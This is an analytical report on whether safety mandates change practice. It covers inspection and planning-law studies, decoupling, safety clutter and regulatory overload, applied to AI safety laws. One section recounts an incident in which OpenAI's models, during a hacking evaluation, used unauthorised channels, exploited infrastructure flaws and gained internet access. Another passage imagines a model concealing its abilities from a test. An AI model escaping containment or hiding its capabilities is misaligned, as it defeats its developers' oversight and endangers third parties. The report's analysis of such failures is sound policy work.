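Choosing workplaces at random matters because inspectors usually visit after an accident or a complaint, so the workplaces they visit tend to have bad records already. Injuries tend to fall after a sudden rise whether or not an inspector comes, which can make an inspection look more effective than it was.

Levine (2012) told Congress that the study counted workers' compensation claims instead of using employers' own injury logs because inspectors often make a company keep better logs. The number of recorded injuries can then rise while the real number falls. After the federal safety agency, OSHA, fined a few large plants for poor records in the late 1980s, the reported injury rates of very large plants more than doubled. Reports of AI incidents could rise for the same reason under the new state laws, even if models became safer.

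The workplaces that Cal/OSHA chose went on to have 9.4 percent fewer injuries than the others, and 26 percent lower injury costs. The estimates are imprecise, and the data would also fit falls as small as 2 percent in injuries and 8 percent in costs. The improvement lasted at least five years, the full period the researchers studied.

They found no sign that inspections damaged the companies. By 2006, 4.4 percent of the inspected companies had gone out of business, compared with 5.6 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. "No detectable job loss" is a fair description, because the data rule out a fall in employment of much more than half a percent. The estimate for sales is less precise, with plausible effects ranging from a fall of 8.4 percent to a rise of 8.8 percent.

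Levine told Congress that the two groups were on average identical except for the luck of the draw. The U.S. Department of Labor disagreed when it reviewed the study. The researchers did not have Cal/OSHA's list of the workplaces in the draw, so they picked the comparison group themselves by matching industry, region and size. The department classed the study as nonexperimental and rated its evidence "moderate". It still thought the inspections had caused at least part of the improvement, because injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

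The same researchers later studied a federal programme that did have a recorded lottery. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* covers 13,251 workplaces, most of them with injury rates two to four times the national average. An inspection reduced serious injuries by 4 percent over about four years and had no significant effect on sales, employment or business survival. If inspections had no effect on injuries, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7 percent of the time, just above the usual 5 percent threshold for significance.

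The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), gives a larger figure of 9 percent over five years. Part of the difference is probably due to the comparison group. Within three years, OSHA had inspected 24 percent of the workplaces that lost the lottery, which made the two groups more alike, and the 4 percent figure does not correct for this. But the researchers committed to the method behind the 4 percent figure before they began, so that figure is the more cautious one to use.

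Johnson and colleagues also calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most. A regulator can therefore get more benefit from the same number of inspections, with roughly the same burden on industry.

None of these studies shows how inspections produce their effect. Levine suggests that employers may fix the faults that inspectors find, learn something from the inspectors or simply pay more attention to safety afterwards. The studies measure the effect of enforcing existing rules, not of passing them. For AI developers, the studies are most relevant to Illinois's yearly audits. But the Illinois auditor is a private firm that the developer chooses and pays, so it may have less effect than a state inspector who visits companies chosen by lottery and can order changes.

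### Laws that require a plan

Frontier AI laws mostly tell a developer to write its own safety plan, so laws that required factories to plan are a closer comparison. In *Management-Based Strategies*, Coglianese and Nash (2006) describe the Toxics Use Reduction Act, which Massachusetts passed in 1989. Companies had to study how toxic chemicals moved through their factories, write a plan for using less of them and have a state-authorised planner certify it. They did not have to follow the plan or meet any target. Thirteen other states have similar laws.

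Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared manufacturing plants in the 14 states with planning laws to plants elsewhere, using data from just over 31,000 plants. Those under the planning laws made larger cuts in the toxic chemicals they released and were more likely to reduce waste at its source, for example by using fewer toxic materials. An earlier presentation of this research put the difference in release cuts at nearly 60,000 pounds, according to Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*.

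The plan made a difference even though nobody had to follow it. Coglianese and Nash explain that looking for improvements costs money, so companies often don't look. Suppose a study of a plant costs $10,000 and has an even chance of finding a change that would save $15,000. The expected saving is $7,500, so a sensible company will not pay for the study. If the law requires the study, the company has to pay for it anyway, and it will make the change if it finds one. Half the plants then use fewer chemicals, although the average plant is $2,500 worse off. The law achieves its purpose even though the strong form of the Porter hypothesis is false in this example.

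The example also answers part of the $10-bill objection. Rational managers can leave money on the ground if searching for it costs more than they expect to find.

Bennear's results depend on plants' own reports of their releases, and a plant that has to write a plan may also start to measure its releases differently. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring by regulators could raise or lower the reported figures, depending on whether regulators can verify them. The 14 states were also not a random sample. Bennear compared changes over time, which accounts for lasting differences between plants, but a state that passes such a law may also be pressuring polluters in other ways.

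That kind of pressure may be part of why planning works. Industry agreed to the Massachusetts law because it feared that campaigners would otherwise get many chemicals banned. When the EPA set goals for cleaning up the Charles River in Boston, the water improved, but researchers attributed much of the improvement to the inspections and enforcement that came with the goals.

Voluntary programmes have a more mixed record. About 300 metal-finishing companies joined one that the EPA launched in 1998, and they reduced their pollution. But many of the improvements had come before the programme began, and the study that Coglianese and Nash cite found that the programme had a limited effect at best.

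Planning can take a lot of management time. A participant at the conference where researchers presented these studies guessed that the paperwork for one federal rule on chemical accidents took nearly 100,000 hours of it a year. Coglianese and Nash conclude that planning laws can produce real improvements but should not be society's main way of protecting the environment. Many people at the conference thought that the largest improvements require a company to invest heavily or adopt a new business strategy, and doubted that a duty to plan would lead it to do either.

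### Evidence from AI developers

There is very little comparable evidence about AI. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on how much they disclose, compared companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice with five that had not: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Midjourney. The researchers believed European policy had made "minimal impact" on transparency so far. The code had appeared halfway through their work, and the EU could not yet impose penalties.

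Now that the EU can enforce the duties, a later edition of the index will be a better test, though still hard to interpret, because companies that were already open about their models may have been more willing to sign. The Act's requirement to publish a summary of training data partly avoids this problem, since it applies whether or not a company signed.

In the United States, the law firm ZwillGen expected that SB 53 might force developers to overhaul their policies and make their model cards more specific. Anthropic wrote a new compliance framework for the law, but this alone does not show that it tested its models any better. No published study seems to measure whether a legal duty has changed a developer's testing or security.

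The leading companies may also have made many of the obvious improvements before the law required them. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) quotes a passage in which California's legislature, like New York's, acknowledged that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily. SB 53 may therefore have little effect on those companies, as with the metal finishers. It could have a larger effect on a company that had no framework.

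The effect of the law will be difficult to separate from other influences. Bennear could compare 14 states with 36 others, but a large developer sells its models throughout the country and comes under California's law wherever it is based. OpenAI tightened its security in the summer of 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, but it did so after its own models had broken into another company's systems. Safeguards that Anthropic built under its own policy are evidence only about self-imposed mandates.

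### How far factories resemble AI developers

The factory rules that worked had several things in common. Companies could act on what they found using methods they already knew or could develop. The harm happened often enough to be counted, and companies faced some pressure to comply, such as inspections or the threat of a ban. It also helped if the results reached people who could change production. Porter and van der Linde advise companies not to leave environmental questions to lawyers or specialists outside the main business. Ambec and colleagues cite case studies in which companies gained more when they made these questions part of ordinary management.

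AI developers can meet some of these conditions. They have plenty of money and skilled engineers, and their researchers are often the same people who would have to make a model safer. Coglianese and Nash doubt that small companies can do much with a duty to plan, but the revenue threshold in the state laws exempts them.

Catastrophic risk is the clearest difference. A factory with 34 employees may have several injuries a year, and 409 such factories together have enough injuries to reveal a 9 percent change. Nobody can measure a 9 percent fall in the chance of an event that has never happened. With only a handful of frontier developers, even a large improvement at one of them would be hard to distinguish from luck.

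The second premise of the Porter hypothesis also applies only partly to AI. A factory pays for the materials it wastes as pollution, so it saves money when it pollutes less. A developer gains when it fixes a model that ignores instructions or cheats on its tasks, because customers want a reliable product. But if a model helps someone make a pathogen, most of the harm falls on people who never bought it. A filter that prevents this may annoy biologists with legitimate questions and bring in no revenue. Companies therefore have less reason to look for this kind of improvement, which strengthens the case for requiring it even though it is less likely to be profitable.

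AI developers may also have too little time to benefit from a mandate. Porter and van der Linde wanted regulators to promise to keep a standard in place for about five years, to give industry a reason to innovate. The productivity gains in Quebec took up to four years to appear. An AI developer may replace its models several times in that period, so a method it develops to comply with this year's rule could be obsolete before its benefits outweigh the effort of developing it. Skills such as test design should stay useful for longer than any particular test.

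Developers are probably most like factories in security. Attempted break-ins, lost passwords and employees with more access than they need are common enough to count, and engineers know how to deal with many of them. The company also suffers directly if someone steals its weights. A duty to find and fix these weaknesses therefore has a good chance of improving the work, especially if an outside tester can check the result. A duty to estimate the chance of catastrophe may still be worth having, but the factory studies give much less reason to expect it to make a developer safer.

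## When compliance separates from the work

Massachusetts factories cut their use of toxic chemicals because someone acted on what the compulsory plans revealed. A company can instead write a good plan, file it and carry on as before, which is called decoupling. Teubner's rule that changes nothing is another example. The term also covers cases where a company follows all its own rules but the procedures don't achieve their purpose.

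### Skipped policies and useless ones

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that many organisations have departments, policies and procedures because society expects them, whether or not the work needs them. Meeting these expectations makes an organisation look legitimate, which brings it money and support. But the expected procedures often fit the work badly. For example, a bus company must run its scheduled routes even when the buses are empty. Outsiders may also make conflicting demands. Strict enforcement would expose these problems, so managers avoid inspecting the work closely and let staff resolve problems informally.

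Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mostly where results are hard to judge. Hospitals, in their example, count the patients they treat, not the ones they cure. A frontier developer's customers soon find out whether a model writes working code, but nobody can easily tell whether it is safe, so the theory predicts more decoupling in safety work than in product work. It also predicts that companies in the same industry will look alike on paper and differ in practice. If so, comparing developers' published safety frameworks will reveal little about how they behave.

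Companies can decouple policy from practice without being dishonest. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations and found that companies under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where local managers responded without company-wide coordination, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes emerged unintentionally.

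Some gaps between policy and practice are easy to measure. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, large American corporations were under pressure to show that they controlled their managers, and many adopted plans to buy back their own shares. Westphal and Zajac, in *Explaining institutional decoupling*, followed these plans for six years and found that some companies bought the shares while others left the plan largely symbolic. Counting only the plans would have overestimated the change.

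Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell argued in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) that researchers had focused on the gap between policy and practice and overlooked a more common and more consequential gap between means and ends. In means–ends decoupling, an organisation carries out its policy faithfully, but the policy doesn't serve its purpose.

Suppose a developer's framework requires staff to test before each release whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. If staff skip the test, policy and practice have separated. If they run it every time but the model conceals what it can do, they are following the policy but it provides no protection. An auditor checking compliance should notice that a test was skipped, but could easily miss that a completed test was useless.

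Means–ends decoupling can also burden an organisation more than skipping the required work would. Bromley and Powell expected it to make organisations more complex, keep them in perpetual reform and divert resources from their core goals. For example, a developer that runs a useless test uses specialists' time that it would have saved by skipping the test.

A regulator that wants to be sure companies do what they promise will prefer rules that are specific, uniform and easy to check. But such rules leave staff less freedom to replace a test that has stopped working, which is a serious drawback when models change every few months.

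All of this assumes that lawmakers want the result they announce. Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024), in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, question that assumption. A legislature that mainly wanted to be seen acting on AI might be satisfied once every developer had published a framework, whatever happened afterwards.

### How paperwork comes to stand for safety

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to anti-discrimination laws. The laws were vague about what employers had to do, so companies set up personnel offices and formal procedures. Courts then treated these procedures as evidence of due diligence, even where employment practices had not changed. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn et al., 2026) calls this pattern symbolic compliance and notes that the legal scholar Ari Waldman later observed it in privacy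 law.

A company has much less reason to change its practices once courts accept a procedure as a sufficient defence. California's SB 813 could allow something similar by making an audit relevant evidence in lawsuits. Developers will have a reason to commission a thorough audit if judges ask what the auditor examined, but to buy the cheapest one if judges ask only whether an audit took place.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described auditing's version of the problem. Auditors often can't inspect the work itself, so they inspect the system of controls around it. They check that a policy exists, the right person signed it and the records are complete. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) summarises Power's later argument that organisations come to care more about being auditable and defensible than about the risk itself.

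A missing signature is far easier to find than a badly designed test. Illinois's auditors could examine the tests, but that takes the same expertise that developers are short of.

Goodhart's law comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when a government relies on them to control the economy. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

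Suppose an evaluation team has 200 hours before a release. It spends 50 hours testing for each of four dangerous abilities, and a 50-hour test has an 80 percent chance of detecting an ability the model has. Outsiders notice that careful developers test for more abilities, and start to rank companies by the number tested. The team can now improve its ranking by spending 10 hours on each of 20 abilities, but a 10-hour test has only a 20 percent chance of detecting an ability the model has.

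If the model has the original four abilities and none of the other 16, the team would expect to find 3.2 of them with the long tests and 0.8 with the short ones. The published number of abilities tested is five times higher with the short tests, but the team would expect to find only a quarter as many. The team may not have meant to deceive anyone, since testing 20 abilities sounds more thorough than testing four.

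### Safety clutter

Drew Rae, David Provan and colleagues coined the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that don't make operations safer. *Safety clutter*, by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, reports that Rae and Provan's group identified three ways it builds up. Several activities may do the same job. A rule may spread beyond where it makes sense, so that office staff follow procedures meant for dangerous field work. Or a simple precaution may acquire so much detail that it becomes a bureaucratic task.

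Provan (2020), in *Safety clutter and what to do about it*, describes a mining site where workers filled in a card before each job to identify hazards. Managers took the completed cards as evidence that the system worked. Provan and the managers went through a month's worth, about 8,000 cards, and found two that named a hazard. The same worker had written both, on consecutive days, about a broken machine. On the third day the machine was still broken but the job needed doing, so the worker did it and went back to ticking the boxes.

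The number of completed cards had become the target, as Goodhart's law would predict. The case also blurs Bromley and Powell's distinction, since the workers followed the policy by filling in the cards, but most had probably stopped looking for hazards.

However, a check that finds few problems isn't necessarily useless. A good test for catastrophic abilities might find nothing for years and still be worth running. The stronger evidence against the cards is that a worker could know a machine was broken, use it anyway and submit a card with every box ticked.

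Clutter accumulates because every audit, meeting and accident is an occasion to add a safety activity, and there are few occasions to remove one. According to AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026), companies often respond to a serious incident with a blanket requirement that applies well beyond the original situation.

Anyone who proposes dropping a form risks seeming not to care about safety, and colleagues may fear prosecution if an accident follows. Removing the form would save many people a few minutes each, but one manager would take the blame for a mistake. Provan knew of a company that still made drivers fill in a journey-plan form after it had begun tracking every vehicle around the clock. When Provan asked why, someone there eventually agreed that they probably didn't need the form.

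Provan believes clutter makes organisations less safe. If a company requires a permit for every job instead of only the dangerous ones, for instance, workers become quick at filling in permits and stop treating the dangerous jobs differently. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal, and Provan runs a safety consultancy. Raheemy and colleagues also want companies to remove clutter, but say nobody has yet established a direct causal link between clutter and serious injuries.

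Their own study used three focus groups and visits to 11 construction sites to classify clutter into 11 types. Many of these types are wasteful parts of an otherwise useful activity, caused by how a company designs or delivers it, so abolishing the whole activity could also remove some protection.

Workers in other industries have similar complaints. In *Identifying safety practices perceived as low value*, Halligan, Janes and Conner (2023) asked healthcare staff in the United Kingdom and Australia which safety practices were of little use. Staff often named paperwork, duplication and "intentional rounding", which means checking on patients at set times. The survey measured opinions, and staff may not notice when a routine check prevents harm.

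Compliance work can do harm as well as waste time. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, point out that a safety activity can reassure people without good reason. A weak test that finds nothing wrong could be worse than no test if managers release a model because of it.

Frontier developers are young companies and have probably accumulated less clutter than construction firms, but the conditions for it are present. Three states have overlapping reporting requirements, and Anthropic already maintains two safety frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic both added safeguards in 2026, but neither seems to have said when it will check whether older ones are still useful.

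### What researchers have found inside AI companies

Most of the direct evidence about AI companies concerns "responsible AI", a broad term for work on matters such as fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. An August 2026 review by Deng and colleagues covers 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who do this work in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. Interviews were used in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, and all nine had published studies of the kind they were reviewing, so they know the field well but are not independent of it.

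More than 120 of the studies found that even people responsible for this work often lacked the expertise to do it well. A similar number reported that companies gave it a lower priority than other AI development. Responsible-AI teams were short of staff and often had to fit their evaluations into a product team's schedule. Some participants said this left time only for superficial checks. Start-ups had more difficulty than large companies, many of which have dedicated teams.

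Shortages of this kind can cause decoupling even when everyone means well. In finance, recruitment and healthcare, where discrimination and privacy laws already apply, companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned people who knew how to do it. One group of researchers found practitioners applying every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picking some to justify the model.

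Decoupling therefore sometimes results from overload. A team with one day to do a week's work will finish the part that other people can see, which is usually the document. Hiring another specialist might fix this, but fining the company for poor documentation would make it worse if the team responded by spending even more of the day on the document.

Many practitioners told researchers that their work risked becoming a box-ticking exercise. Deng and colleagues conclude that the pattern Edelman found in personnel offices "may already be emerging" in responsible AI. Their caution is appropriate because interviews can show that people worry about symbolic compliance, but not how common it is.

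The findings may not apply to frontier developers. Most of the studies looked at older kinds of AI, such as systems that predict or classify, and Deng and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies that still need study. These companies have more money than most firms in the review and employ many people who joined because they care about safety. They also release models under intense competition, which practitioners elsewhere blamed for shallow testing.

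### The Governance Inversion Hypothesis

In ordinary decoupling, a powerless ethics committee has little effect on the work. In June 2026, Victor Frimpong, a lecturer at SBS Swiss Business School, made the stronger claim that, under some conditions, adding such structures reduces an organisation's control over its AI. Frimpong calls this the Governance Inversion Hypothesis.

The hypothesis depends on separating governance formalisation from governance control. Formalisation means visible structures such as committees, policies and reporting systems. Control is the ability to change how an AI system behaves, limit its use or stop it. A bank could have three committees but no one able to switch off a faulty lending model, while an engineer at a bank without committees could have that authority. Frimpong proposes four mechanisms by which more formalisation can lead to less control.

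| Mechanism | How control declines | How well it fits a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation of authority | Legal, risk, compliance and technical teams each hold part of a decision, and nobody clearly owns it | Plausible as duties multiply, though Illinois's auditors must check that senior compliance staff have real authority |
| Symbolic governance expansion | Visible committees and policies multiply without gaining power over releases | Plausible, but outsiders rarely see who can stop a release |
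| Externalisation of control | The organisation remains accountable for systems that its suppliers run and change | Poor for the models, which the developer builds itself; better for the software it buys |
| Authority paralysis | Reviews, unclear responsibilities and fear of liability delay urgent action | Depends on what happens while people are still deciding |

Frimpong's paper is conceptual and reports no data. It mostly concerns organisations that buy AI, such as banks, hospitals, insurers and public bodies. Frimpong expects inversion mainly where AI is complex, suppliers are powerful and internal authority is weak. These limits are sensible, but they make the hypothesis hard to refute, because its defenders could say that a well-governed company in full control of its AI didn't meet the conditions.

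Frimpong lists signs researchers could look for, including slow escalation and unclear veto rights. A useful test would measure how long companies took to stop a malfunctioning system before and after a new duty took effect. Comparing heavily regulated companies with lightly regulated ones would be less convincing, because large banks are likely to have both more rules and more scattered authority for reasons unrelated to AI.

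The hypothesis also assumes that concentrated authority improves control. This is probably true when a model has to be stopped, since an engineer who needs four signatures to shut it down may be too late. But a rule about releases can be meant to scatter authority. A safety team with a veto makes releases slower and less coherent, and a company may want that. OpenAI's policy of pausing an activity unless staff can quickly show that an alert is false deals with much of the problem of slow shutdowns, because indecision leads to a pause.

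### Whether new laws would miss the causes of the Hugging Face breach

Critics made a more specific charge of decoupling after a security failure at OpenAI in July 2026, in which its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. A bill in the Senate by September would have legally required frontier developers to minimise catastrophic risks and submit to federal assessments. OpenAI wanted national rules on testing, audits and incident reports, and Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work inside the laboratories. The critics objected that none of these proposals dealt with the engineering faults that had let the models out, such as weak isolation of the test environment, and some concluded that preventing another breach was not the main aim.

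The immediate fault was technical. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure and gained internet access. One of the flaws was in a supplier's software, and nobody had known about it, so no statute could have required OpenAI to repair it.

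OpenAI's technical report on the breach describes two earlier incidents. In May, the company's models used the same software in unexpected ways to communicate with one another, and in early July they compromised it and caused an outage. Whether anyone connected these events and could have halted the tests is a question of how the company was organised. The report also concludes that the monitoring OpenAI uses on its products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe. The company therefore had a suitable safeguard but was not relying on it where the models were most dangerous.

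OpenAI's repairs are similarly mixed. It is making engineering changes to restrict network access and confine what models can run, and it is also extending its monitoring and centralising its incident response. This is the company's own account, and a company has reasons to present a failure as one it now understands. OpenAI also arranged for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to assess the models' behaviour and publish their findings (OpenAI, 2026).

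The critics are right that the proposals leave out the technical details, but this objection is weaker than it sounds. As with tests, a method of isolation written into a statute would soon be out of date, and OpenAI had good reason to fix its own network without a law. The critics' conclusion about motives doesn't follow, because duties to report incidents and submit to checks could help with many kinds of failure, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

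It matters more whether the required process examines the engineering itself. An auditor who asked whether OpenAI had an isolated environment for dangerous tests would have learned that it did, while a tester who tried to break out of it might have found the flaw, or at least noticed that the models were using the software in odd ways. Both could count as independent checks under a loosely written law, and a company that wanted an easy audit would choose the auditor.

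California's SB 53 had been in force for about six months when the breach happened. The breach shows that a legal duty to publish and follow a safety framework does not guarantee that a laboratory can contain its own models. The law may still have prevented other breaches, so one breach is not enough to conclude that it is useless.

### Symbols that gain force

A policy that a company adopts for show can later start to affect its work, though critics of symbolic compliance usually describe a company at one moment. Deng and colleagues found signs of this change across their 161 studies. Early studies often described companies that tested for fairness only after a public scandal, or because one employee insisted. Research since 2023 has more often found established procedures, specialised jobs and, for some staff, performance targets that include good documentation.

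Different studies interviewed different people, which may explain part of the change. One researcher avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought the industry had begun to take AI ethics more seriously, but the interviews measured only their impressions. Recent studies still report that companies neglect ethics work when it conflicts with a release, so new job titles have not solved this problem.

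A symbolic policy can gain force because people inside the company start to use it. Practitioners told researchers that they cite regulations to get money and staff from their managers, sometimes before the regulations take effect. Someone hired to write an impressive policy may also expect colleagues to follow it. Meyer and Rowan similarly wrote in 1977 that people who commit themselves to a ceremonial structure also commit to "making things work out backstage".

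State laws let New York and Illinois fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so a promise made for appearances can become expensive. The developer can then keep the promise or publish a weaker framework. Employees who object to the weaker version can quote the old text, but they may not have the authority to delay a release.

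## When demands exceed capacity

A developer is overloaded when the promises in its safety framework add up to more work than its staff can do, so it can break some of them even if it means to keep them all. Companies facing new rules often claim to be overloaded, but many are only paying more than they would like. The best-known studies of regulation and innovation mostly measure this extra cost.

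### What counts as overload

A company is overloaded when added demands use up a scarce resource that it cannot expand in time, making its work slower or worse. If a rule creates 500 hours of legal work and a law firm can do it before the deadline, the rule adds expense but not overload. If the hours have to come from the four people who can test a model for biological risks, and training a fifth takes a year, the company cannot get those hours by the deadline, however much it spends.

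Economists would describe the difference with a shadow price, which is what one more hour of a resource would be worth to the company. A company that can hire freely keeps hiring until another hour is worth about what it costs. When it can't hire, another hour can be worth much more than it costs. Suppose a specialist costs $300 an hour, but each extra hour this month would save $5,000 in delays. A report that takes the specialist 20 hours then appears in the accounts as $6,000 but costs the company $100,000 in delays that the specialist could have prevented. The gap between the shadow price and the hourly cost would be a good measure of overload, but developers don't publish it and probably don't calculate it.

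A form that annoys everyone is an inconvenience rather than overload if staff have spare time to complete it. A compulsory waiting period is not overload either, because it deliberately delays work without taking up staff capacity.

The extra time needed to learn a new rule is harder to identify because it can at first look exactly like overload. Suppose a team's first quarterly risk summary takes 60 hours, and practice cuts the time by a fifth each quarter, to 48, 38 and then 31 hours. A team with 35 spare hours a quarter falls about 41 hours behind over the first three quarters, then keeps up. A team with 10 spare hours falls behind for more than two years. Both teams would complain in the first year, and a survey at that point could not show which would recover. If lawmakers rewrote the requirements every year and the time went back up to 60 hours, even the team with 35 spare hours would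 be short of time in three quarters out of four.

### How it happens

When a rule diverts specialists, quality usually suffers before speed does. The law sets the report's deadline and competition largely sets the release date, so the depth of testing is the easiest thing to cut. Outsiders may not notice the cut because the report and the release both still come out on time.

Approval steps can multiply each other's work, which is not apparent from any single rule. Suppose an experiment needs approval from three reviewers in turn. Each reviewer rejects one proposal in five, and a rejected proposal starts again with the first reviewer. The chance of passing all three in one attempt is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, so the average proposal needs 1.95 attempts. If a new law adds a fourth reviewer, the chance falls to 41 percent and the average rises to 2.44 attempts. The first reviewer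 now receives a quarter more proposals, even though their own task is the same. If they were already working at 90 percent of capacity, they can no longer keep up. Letting a revised proposal go straight back to whoever rejected it would avoid most of this extra work.

Extra staff are little help when rules conflict. A privacy rule might require a developer to delete users' conversations promptly, while a safety rule might require it to keep them long enough to investigate misuse. Lawyers and managers would have to find an interpretation of the rules that both regulators accepted, and engineers could not finish the storage system until they did.

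A company that can't comply with a rule precisely may do much more than the rule requires. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers to ensure it complied, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Presumably the company had no quick and reliable way to separate the customers the order covered from the rest. The government later lifted the restrictions and Anthropic restored the models.

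People also adapt to slow reviews by avoiding them. A researcher who expects to wait two months for permission may choose an experiment that doesn't need any, and there will be no record of the one they didn't run. Companies can likewise avoid rules by dropping products, leaving a market or staying below the size at which a rule applies. Economists have studied these company choices because they appear in public data.

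### The French 50-employee threshold

A French company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of its payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative, among other duties. French statistics show an unusual number of companies just below that size. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen (2023) asked whether the threshold also discourages invention, since a successful invention tends to make a company grow.

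The researchers combined tax and patent records from 1994 to 2007 for 182,347 French companies that had 10 to 100 employees at the start. The share of companies with a patent rose steadily with size, dipped just below 50 employees, and rose more slowly above 50. Companies of different sizes may differ in other ways, so the researchers also looked at what happened when foreign demand for a company's products grew for reasons outside its control. They measured this demand for 20,640 exporting manufacturers by how much each export market bought from countries other than France. Growing demand normally led to more patents two years later, but the effect was much weaker in companies with 45 to 49 employees.

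Aghion and colleagues then used an economic model to estimate that the rules worked like a 2.6 percent tax on profits and lowered innovation in the whole economy by 5.7 percent, equivalent to cutting annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. Most of the loss came from companies that innovated less once they reached a certain size, not from the dip just below the threshold.

The 5.7 percent figure is a model estimate that assumes the regulations cause the slower rise above 50 employees. American and British data, where no such threshold applies, did not show the same change. The effect was also confined to minor inventions. Patents that other inventors cited often, or whose text was unusually novel, showed no drop near the threshold. One explanation is that a company about to take on the extra duties has reason to try for an invention big enough to take it well past 50 employees. Allowing for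 this reduced the estimated loss to 5.3 percent.

The economists Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu argued in 2022 that some companies misreport their headcount. The cluster at 49 employees is less pronounced in social security records, which are harder to manipulate than the tax data. Aghion and colleagues replied that their estimate of the total loss relies mainly on companies well away from the threshold, so it would hold despite some false reporting nearby. This reply is a good defence of the 5.7 percent estimate but a weaker defence of the dip.

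None of this shows overload, because a company that stays at 49 employees has understood the rule and decided that growing is not worth it. Part of the implied tax may well be managers' time, but the data cannot separate that from wages and fees. The researchers also did not count the benefits of the rules. They mention better insurance for employees, more involvement in running the company and greater trust, but leave the question of whether these outweigh the loss to future work.

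The $500 million revenue threshold in the American state laws could have a similar effect, but successful AI developers grow too fast for it to matter much. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share prospectus, puts Anthropic's revenue growth at 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026 and treats this as a disappointment. A company growing at a similar rate would not hold its revenue below the threshold to avoid writing a safety framework.

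### Apps after the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. It required companies that handle Europeans' personal data to protect it, ask for consent in many cases, and respond when people ask to see or delete their data. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate at which new ones arrived fell by 47 percent.

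Some of the missing apps would have been successful, since the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total number of new apps. From these figures, Janßen and colleagues estimated that the law would eventually reduce the value that consumers get from apps by 32 percent. They explain that developers can't predict which apps will succeed, so a rule that discourages attempts also prevents some successes. The same could happen inside an AI company if a slow review process discouraged small experiments.

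Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google had been removing apps from its store at the same time. In December 2017 the company announced a minimum technical standard for apps, and it then removed those whose developers had not updated them. The number of apps fell by 116,654 in a single day, more than a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store lost none in the quarter when the GDPR took effect and about a tenth over the following quarters, much as it had before. Janßen and colleagues had considered changes in Google's policies and thought they came too early or too late to explain the drop, but the Oxford researchers believe Janßen and colleagues overlooked this one.

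The objection badly weakens the claim that the GDPR removed a third of all apps. It weakens the finding about new apps less, since deleting old apps does not directly stop anyone from launching new ones. But the Oxford researchers note that Google had also become stricter about copies and other low-quality submissions, which would explain some of the fall in new apps. They accept that the law may have made some apps unviable. A proper comparison is difficult because the GDPR applies to any company with European users, wherever it is based, so few apps are unaffected.

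A survey of 650 German app developers by Janßen and colleagues in October 2019 comes closer to measuring overload. When asked about the challenges of complying, 85 percent named administrative burdens, 48 percent additional costs and 36 percent a lack of knowledge about the law's details. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. One developer had removed several small apps to reduce risk because the legal situation was unclear.

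A developer who doesn't know what a law requires lacks capacity, at least until someone explains it. Most of the other survey answers are consistent with an ordinary rise in costs, and the survey missed anyone who had already given up. The researchers' model also assumes that a developer launches an app if the expected revenue exceeds the cost, and it treats the law as a change in that cost. They found that apps became less intrusive after the law, partly continuing an earlier trend, but they put no value on the extra privacy, so the 32 percent loss leaves out that benefit.

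### Data storage after the GDPR

In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) used records from a large cloud-computing company to see how its customers reacted to the GDPR. They compared companies that operated only within the EU with similar American ones from 2015 to 2021. Two years after the law took effect, the European companies stored 26 percent less data and used 15 percent less computing than the comparison suggested they otherwise would have.

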